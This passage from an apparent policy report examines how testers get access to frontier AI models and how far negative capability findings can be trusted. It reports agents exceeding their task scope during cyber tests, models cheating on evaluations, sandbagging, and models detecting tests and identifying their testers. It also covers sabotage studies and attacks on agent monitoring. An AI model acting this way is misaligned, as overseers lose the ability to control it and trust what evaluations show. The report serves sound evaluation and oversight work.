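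Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs, or 21 per cent of its 43, compared with 3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a poor guide to other settings. The runs were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But in other runs the agent had what it needed and exceeded its scope anyway.

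The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, and none broke out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems. Nobody was watching what they did with the connection. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI has since started requiring staff to justify internet access for each test. Cyber tests used to include it by default. AISI is also building finer controls over which parts of the network an agent can reach, and adding real-time monitoring that can block out-of-bounds actions. It checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, and limits in advance how much damage a model could do if it ignored its instructions. In August, OpenAI reported similar problems in tests by two outside partners, where its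 models had gone beyond the intended boundaries.

Tighter controls make a test less realistic. In its later study of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used another model to simulate the internet. This protected people outside the test, but it often led the tested model to reason about whether its surroundings were real.

### Special interfaces and the developer's premises

The simplest way to give deeper access is through a special account. The tester sends requests over the internet as a customer would, but can use versions that customers can't. METR had this kind of access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

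Access to activations or gradients needs a more complex interface. The tester writes a program, for example one that applies a probe to the activations. The developer checks the program and runs it on the servers that hold the model. The program returns only the results both sides have agreed on, such as one score per prompt, and the system logs every operation. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access.

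Running the program next to the model keeps the output small. If a model has 80 layers and computes 8,000 activations per layer for each token, stored in two bytes each, exporting them all would produce about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. A probe score takes only a few bytes, so the developer can set a low limit on outgoing data without hindering the tester. If the model had a trillion weights of two bytes each, stealing a full copy under a limit of one gigabyte a day would take more than five years. The limit would do little to protect design secrets such as the network's width, because they fit in a single line of text.

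A tester can also travel to the developer and work on its machines. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for visiting auditors: screening, escorts, supervised rooms for reading documents, accounts that expire automatically, and access only to what the job requires. These precautions suit material that a company would never send over a network. Working on site takes both sides more time than using an interface, and a government tester has to bring its private tasks into the developer's building.

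### Secure enclaves

When testers use an interface or visit the developer, the developer can usually see their tasks. It could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the next model's scores. Secure enclaves are meant to protect both sides' secrets. An enclave is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. It also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which outsiders can check in a process called attestation.

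AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with confidential data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side puts its confidential material on its own server, next to an invented copy in the same format. The researcher writes the test using only the invented copies.
2. The researcher submits the code, with rules for what may go in, what may come out and when it may run. Both organisations read the code and approve it.
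3. Either side can use attestation to check that the enclave is running the software they approved.
4. The model and the test questions travel to the enclave in encrypted form. The test runs, the authorised people receive the results, and the enclave shuts down and deletes whatever is left.

In this pilot, GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret test set. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. At that pace, a tester who changed the code 50 times while tuning its elicitation, and needed fresh approval each time, would spend about 22 hours on approvals, nearly all of the three working days AISI had with Claude Opus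 4.6. Approving a whole family of tests in advance would avoid most of the delay.

The pilot also left technical problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's design, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would matter for a closed model. A leading model also needs many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of traffic between them could reveal information about the model.

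Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by protecting both sides' confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini model by outside groups, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from 2025, although Google calls it "frontier class". Both accounts describe sending prompts and scoring answers, and neither mentions fine-tuning or reading activations, so the pilot made black-box testing more confidential but did not give testers deeper access.

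The US centre is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research such methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) presents this research as groundwork for voluntary standards and reports no test of any model.

Enclaves could be especially useful to a government with secret tests, but the developer still has to approve the code, so the tester would need to keep everything sensitive in the data. That is easy when the test is a list of questions, but much harder when it is a simulated network, because the secret may be how the network itself works.

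### Classified facilities

Governments can also protect secret tests by having the developer install a copy of the model on computers approved for classified work, where officials with security clearances test it.

In 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude into a top-secret environment for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists could ask it questions there that would have given away secrets elsewhere. The NNSA later listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one. It restricted the list but did not classify it, so Anthropic's engineers could use it to build a classifier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

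The list solved a problem in all classified testing. A developer without clearances can't read the transcripts of its own model's failures, so it can correct only the failures the government finds a way to describe. The method also puts a second copy of the model outside the company, though in a place where it is hard to steal.

| Method | Where the weights are | Who can see the tester's tasks | Use on leading closed models |
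|---|---|---|---|
| Special interface | Developer's servers | Developer, unless it agrees not to keep them | Used for helpful-only versions and raw reasoning; no published case of a government tester reading activations |
| Developer's premises | Developer's servers | Developer | Used by private evaluators working inside the companies |
| Secure enclave | Inside the enclave, encrypted | Tester; the developer sees the code | Piloted on a small commercial model |
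| Classified facility | Government-approved computers | Government | Used by the NNSA with Claude |

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months with access similar to an employee's, and can follow a model through training and question the people who built it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have carried out these pledges quite differently.

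Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. Accenture was an awkward choice because the two firms already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they do other significant business.

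METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is closer to the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

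OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with four private groups, each with a defined task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will work under "scoped rules of access". METR's task is to study the largest training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will use its own tools to read models' internals during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

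Apollo's staff can see OpenAI's code, training data and intermediate checkpoints, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to. It may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

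The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessments are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar complaints. The criticism is fair if the standard is an employee's access. But the programme is a large step up from a few days of queries before a launch, because it lets outsiders examine how training may have produced a behaviour.

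Anthropic and OpenAI worried about what information evaluators would leave with. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The parties also discussed having company employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now works with both companies, so such a ban would have to apply to individuals.

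Testers working inside a company can find things that queries would miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses. But the public may not be able to check what insiders conclude. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public version of METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research left out some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk.

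None of the evaluators that the two companies have named is a government body. A state institute given the same terms as METR could read the unredacted evidence and pass it to ministers without publishing it. That would resolve much of the dispute over redactions, but the institute would still need the companies' invitation to get access.

### Access by right in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to work.

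The Code leaves developers a lot of room to decide how much access to give. Charnock and colleagues explain that developers can meet any one of its three standards, which range from "best practice" to "more innovative" processes. One developer could let testers only query its model, another could also give them access to the model's activations, and both could claim to have met the standard. The Code is more specific about time. It sets 20 business days for most tests, which is several times as long as AISI had with any Claude model whose test period is known.

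These provisions cover evaluators whom the developer appoints, so they give a government tester no rights of its own. A developer could appoint AISI but would not have to. It can also go without an evaluator if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

AEF-1, a private standard that Charnock and colleagues also discuss, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access a tester needs therefore depends on the claim being tested. A tester of capabilities could ask for a helpful-only version, and a tester of safeguards could ask for the production version. AEF-1 does not list the access each claim requires, and it cannot compel a developer to provide any. If the access is insufficient, a tester following the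 standard can decline the work or make a narrower claim.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to compel access to general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an ordinary interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

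A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to establish what a request can include.

The wording of Article 92 could support quite deep access. "Technical means and tools" might well cover token probabilities, activations or a fine-tuning service. It is less certain that the Commission could require a helpful-only version, because it may ask for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could argue that a variant it never sold is a different model. The Commission could answer that it needs a helpful-only version to assess the risk of stolen weights. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements,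 including the role of independent experts, to implementing rules that the Commission has to adopt. It also sets no period of access before a launch, so it does not guarantee the early access that AISI and CAISI get by agreement.

### Access by agreement in the United States

American policy does the reverse, providing for early access but giving the government no power to compel it. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could offer their models to the government. The order expressly rules out reading this as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. The government could get access for "up to 30 days" before a model goes to other trusted partners, who may themselves get it well before the public does. There is no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would be within the terms.

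To protect the developer, the order makes access subject to detailed rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. It does not specify which version of the model the government receives, whether the safeguards are on, or whether testers can see the model's reasoning, fine-tune it or examine its internals. The framework may settle these points, but it was still unpublished in September. The accord that Anthropic and OpenAI signed at the White House later that month does not settle them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and the companies choose them.

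The missing detail about versions matters even before the 30 days begin, when the NSA's director decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". As in the earlier example, a model might complete 40 per cent of harmful tasks in its helpful-only version but 2 per cent in its production version. If the threshold lay between those figures, whether the model was covered would depend on which version was tested. Because the measurements are classified, outsiders could not tell whether the choice of version had decided the outcome.

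## Which dangerous capabilities can be ruled out at each level of access?

A government agency that places a model below a danger threshold is claiming that the model cannot do something, which is harder to support than a claim that it can. One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, however little access the tester had. After the July 2026 incident, AISI could say that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" while it was still investigating the causes. To rule an ability out, a tester has to put an upper limit on how often the model could succeed and show that the limit also holds outside the test.

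Successes also need checking, because a model that looked up the answer has not shown that it can attack a network. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success also shows only what the tested configuration can do. Neither of the models behind the July incident was on sale in the configuration AISI used, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

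### What a run of failures excludes

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the highest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing only failures. That value is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on success per attempt | At that limit, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
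|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. To show that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5 per cent, a tester needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker might make, or about 5,800 for 100 attempts.

The upper limit on the success rate also depends on the confidence level. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to decline a question, uses the same formula at 90 per cent confidence and gets a limit of 13.4 per cent after 16 failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit would be 17 per cent.

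The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in tests they often aren't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for tests whose items resemble each other. If a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 to roughly 1.9 per cent. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has made one attempt, not a hundred.

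The limit covers only the version, prompts, tools and budget that the tester used. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing whole AI systems, notes that "a bound is not a measurement", so after 300 failures the true rate could be just under 1 per cent, or zero. Kaur shows that clean results put no limit on harm in real use unless the tester can link the test to real use, because all the harm could come from requests that the test left out.

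One success shows that a model can do something, but it doesn't show how often a product gives harmful answers. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts to find out whether that rate is 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the tester would expect about five harmful answers. By Kaur's figures, getting none favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and getting one favours it by about 7 to 1. A single failure in a test of safeguards is therefore much less informative than a single success in a test of ability.

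### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, long used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target, then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack. The developer also lists "defeaters", the ways in which the argument could fail. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a more demanding argument, in which the model still fails the tasks after fine-tuning and remains unable to do them as the developer modifies it while it is in use.

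If a model has failed all ten unaided runs of AISI's "Cooling Tower" attack on industrial control systems, the upper limit on its success rate is 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 runs in total, all of them failures. They would cost about $50,000 and take about four days with 50 copies running at once, assuming $168 and 15.4 hours a run, the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network.

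The tester next has to find out where the model failed. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but the model got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the test hardly measured its skill with industrial equipment. The tester could start some runs past the office computers to measure the two skills separately.

The tester's elicitation must be at least as good as the attacker's. According to Goemans and colleagues, a modest attempt may be enough if the concern is a novice, but if it is an expert, the tester needs to use tools, agent software and fine-tuning. The tester should stop only when no known method promises a large improvement. Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens a run, so its failures are weak evidence that it would also fail for an attacker who uses more.

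To check whether a set-up can detect a skill, testers can run it on a positive control, which is a model they know has that skill. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, could serve as one. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a model equally good at the task would fail ten times in a row only 3 per cent of the time. Ten failures are therefore good evidence that a model is weaker than that checkpoint, but poor evidence against a success rate of 5 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts 60 per cent of the time.

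Kaur argues that nobody can interpret a negative result without knowing how often the method detects a skill that a model has. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has the skill. If the method detects the skill in nine of ten models that have it, and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers that probability to 9 per cent. If it detects the skill in only two of ten, the probability falls to 44 per cent. Kaur adds that developers often build models that could serve as controls but almost never report the detection rate.

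The control will mislead the tester if the model under test recognises the test and sandbags (deliberately underperforms) while the control does not. Evidence against sandbagging therefore has to come from the model under test. The tester can read that model's raw reasoning and fine-tune it on other simulated networks, then check whether it completes the one used in the test. Goemans and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this purpose, although it depends on good demonstrations.

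A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability also needs a safety margin. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed half the steps of "The Last Ones" on average and never finished it. Two months later, Mythos Preview finished it. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months, and later models improved faster than either estimate. If a model can handle only tasks half as long as the dangerous one, its successor may be able to complete the dangerous task in less than five months. The tested model can also improve without new training, as people find better tools for it or give it larger budgets.

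Finally, the tester has to repeat some runs on the released version to check that the finding applies to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds.

If the model passed every step, the tester could write that this version failed the attack in 299 runs of 100 million tokens each, without classifiers, with named tools and after fine-tuning on similar networks. The tester could add that the same set-up brought out the skill in a model known to have it. This claim is much narrower than "the model cannot attack industrial systems", but a reader could check every part of it.

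### Four kinds of danger

Testers can ask hundreds of short questions about chemistry and biology in a few hours, so they can usually collect enough data. Refusals are the main obstacle to measuring what a model knows, which is why a helpful-only version helps most here. If that version answers badly on a broad set of questions, it probably lacks much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning is still useful if the developer tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, because Che and colleagues found that a few examples can bring it back.

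It is much harder to judge from a model's answers whether it could help someone cause harm. Testers cannot safely ask anyone to make a weapon, so AI Security Institute staff use harmless substitute tasks and ask experts whether the tasks are realistic. Uplift studies measure the real risk more directly, but they are slow, and even full access to a model's weights would not shorten them.

A cyber attack takes many steps, so a model that gets slightly better at each one can go from nearly always failing to often succeeding. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 3 per cent of its attacks and has a 70 per cent chance of failing ten in a row. At 98 per cent per step, it completes about half. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but the example shows why a finding that a model cannot complete an attack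 may hold only until the next checkpoint. Time, tokens and good tools add most to cyber tests because they affect every step and allow more runs.

Tests also need to be broad. The institute has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Goemans and colleagues add that no test can cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, and they propose monitoring for those after release. Even a thorough test can therefore rule out only familiar attacks.

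Autonomous operation includes doing long projects without help, or surviving and spreading outside human control. It raises the same problems as cyber attack but over longer periods, and a tester with three days cannot watch a model work for three weeks. Testers can instead test a single step that the task requires, such as acquiring computing power. If the model reliably fails that step, it cannot complete the task by that route. It might find another route, though, so the strength of the argument depends on how completely testers have identified the possible routes.

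The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how short tests can miss behaviour that appears in longer ones. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but the institute says the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company.

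Testers can address some concealed misbehaviour by assessing what a model is able to do. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes two arguments based on ability: that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals without getting caught, and that a scheming model could not do unacceptable harm. Both arguments get harder to make as models improve. A tester then has to show that a model able to deceive people would not do so. In November 2025 AISI called this kind of testing "a significantly harder scientific problem".

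The zero-success formula fails if a model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, because even 10,000 clean test runs then put no upper bound on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. Testers also struggle to disguise their tests. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had identified the institute by name from inside a sealed test environment and worked out who was operating it, despite AISI's countermeasures.

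In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities for sabotage. They also placed the models partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether the models would continue it. The second test can show testers more about what could happen after sabotage starts, which models may rarely do on their own, but it doesn't measure how often they would start it.

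The table shows how much each kind of access strengthens a negative finding. Published experiments, test records or monitoring support the entries marked E, and entries marked I are inferences. Many of the experiments used open models, so applying their results to leading closed models is also an inference.

| Access | Chemical and biological help | Cyber attack | Autonomous operation | Concealed misbehaviour |
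|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production version | Little, because refusals hide knowledge (E) | Little if filters block steps (I) | Some, since few tasks prompt refusals (I) | Essential, because removing refusals changes behaviour (E) |
| Helpful-only version, classifiers off | Most (E) | Much, if the model would otherwise refuse (I) | Little (I) | Can mislead (E) |
| More time, tokens and better tools | Some, as with web browsing (E) | Most (E) | Most (I) | Some, as later use can reveal more (E) |
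| Raw reasoning | Helps to spot partial answers (I) | Helps to separate inability from tool faults and cheating (E) | Same as for cyber attack (E) | Most at present, but less as models write less down (E) |
| Fine-tuning | Can restore removed knowledge (E) | Can expose hidden skills (E) | Uncertain, because good demonstrations are hard to write (I) | Can expose hidden skills (E) but not motives (I) |
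| Activations and weights | Little beyond fine-tuning (I) | Little beyond fine-tuning (I) | Little (I) | Perhaps much in future; current detectors are unreliable (E) |

Concealed misbehaviour is the only kind that testers cannot firmly rule out with any available access. Some of the evidence also comes from the developer, such as assurances that training did not teach the model to hide its intentions. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible.

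### How reports word a negative finding

Testers and developers say so plainly when they find that a model has a dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cyber ability. Testers and developers word negative findings more cautiously, but their degree of caution does not always match how much access the testers had.

| Finding | Wording | Access behind it |
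|---|---|---|
| AISI on whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, April 2026 | "we cannot say for sure" | Simulated networks without defenders; 100 million tokens a run; safeguard settings not disclosed |
| AISI on Mythos Preview's failure at Cooling Tower, April 2026 | "does not necessarily show that the model is bad at executing attacks" | As above |
| Souly and colleagues on four models, April 2026 | "no confirmed instances of research sabotage" | Refusals in place; raw reasoning for the Claude models but not for GPT-5 |
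| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3's cyber ability, July 2026 | "trails leading US frontier closed weight models" | Published weights |
| AISI on data filtering in protein models, October 2026 | "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" | Published weights |
| Anthropic on mistakes in its own processes for Mythos Preview, 2026 | "do not believe these errors pose significant safety risks" | The developer's own access |
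| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests, September 2026 | "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" | The developer's own access |

The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower within weeks, which justified AISI's caution. Anyone who had read "could not complete" as "cannot attack industrial systems" would have been wrong about the model, and perhaps about the version already in use.

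AISI's staff could read the Claude models' reasoning but not GPT-5's, so a finding of "no confirmed instances" is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than about the Claude models. A summary that gives one result for all four models omits this difference.

Comparisons with other models are easier to defend. The two institutes could show that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models without estimating its maximum capability, provided they elicited each model's capabilities about equally well. But the leading models keep improving, so a model that trails them can still be dangerous.

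Developers also qualify their conclusions, even though they have deeper access than any government tester. OpenAI added its sentence about observed failures six days after it published the system card. Anthropic admitted errors in how it had trained, monitored, evaluated and secured Mythos Preview. It considered these errors tolerable at the model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard would not be good enough for much more capable models. Its judgement that the errors were tolerable depends on an estimate of the model's ability, which errors in evaluation could have made too low.

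METR's 2025 conclusions about GPT-5 were more definite, but they depended on assurances from OpenAI. METR listed those assurances, so readers could see what would overturn the conclusions.

None of the wordings in the table gives a rate that the tester can exclude, and this omission is common. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another. A tester who has run 50 attempts without a success can report an upper limit of 6 per cent on the success rate without new access or further tests.

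### Is a helpful-only version with enough time sufficient?

Many current decisions depend on finding that a model has a dangerous capability. If a government learns that a model can attack networks, it can warn defenders, press for stronger safeguards or limit who gets the model. It doesn't need permission to fine-tune the model or access to its activations to confirm a success it has already seen. Leading models now succeed at many of the hardest available tests, so testers often have nothing left to rule out.

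Experiments on ordinary underperformance also favour the simpler arrangement. In OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. An institute might learn more from 20 extra days with a helpful-only version than from activations it has no time to study.

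This argument is weakest when a decision depends on a negative finding. A model judged to be just below a threshold may not get the extra tests and stronger safeguards that one just above it gets, so a false negative removes later checks that might have caught the error. The same applies when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since anyone could then fine-tune the model. For such cases, Goemans and colleagues' standard for expert attackers includes fine-tuning, so a helpful-only version alone does not meet it.

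A helpful-only version can also sandbag, as AISI's auditing games suggested. Models increasingly recognise tests and sometimes write down little of their reasoning, so testers have fewer grounds than in 2024 to assume that a model that keeps failing is doing its best. More time with the same version will not help if the model sandbags on every attempt.

Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations would address much of this for a model close to a threshold, without giving the tester the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that companies have let outside evaluators fine-tune their models before, and judge their middle level of access, which includes fine-tuning, to be "clearly within reach" today.

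A helpful-only version is the wrong one to test for concealed misbehaviour, however long the tester has it. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from the Mythos Preview case that tests before release remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring developers to renew their authorisation.
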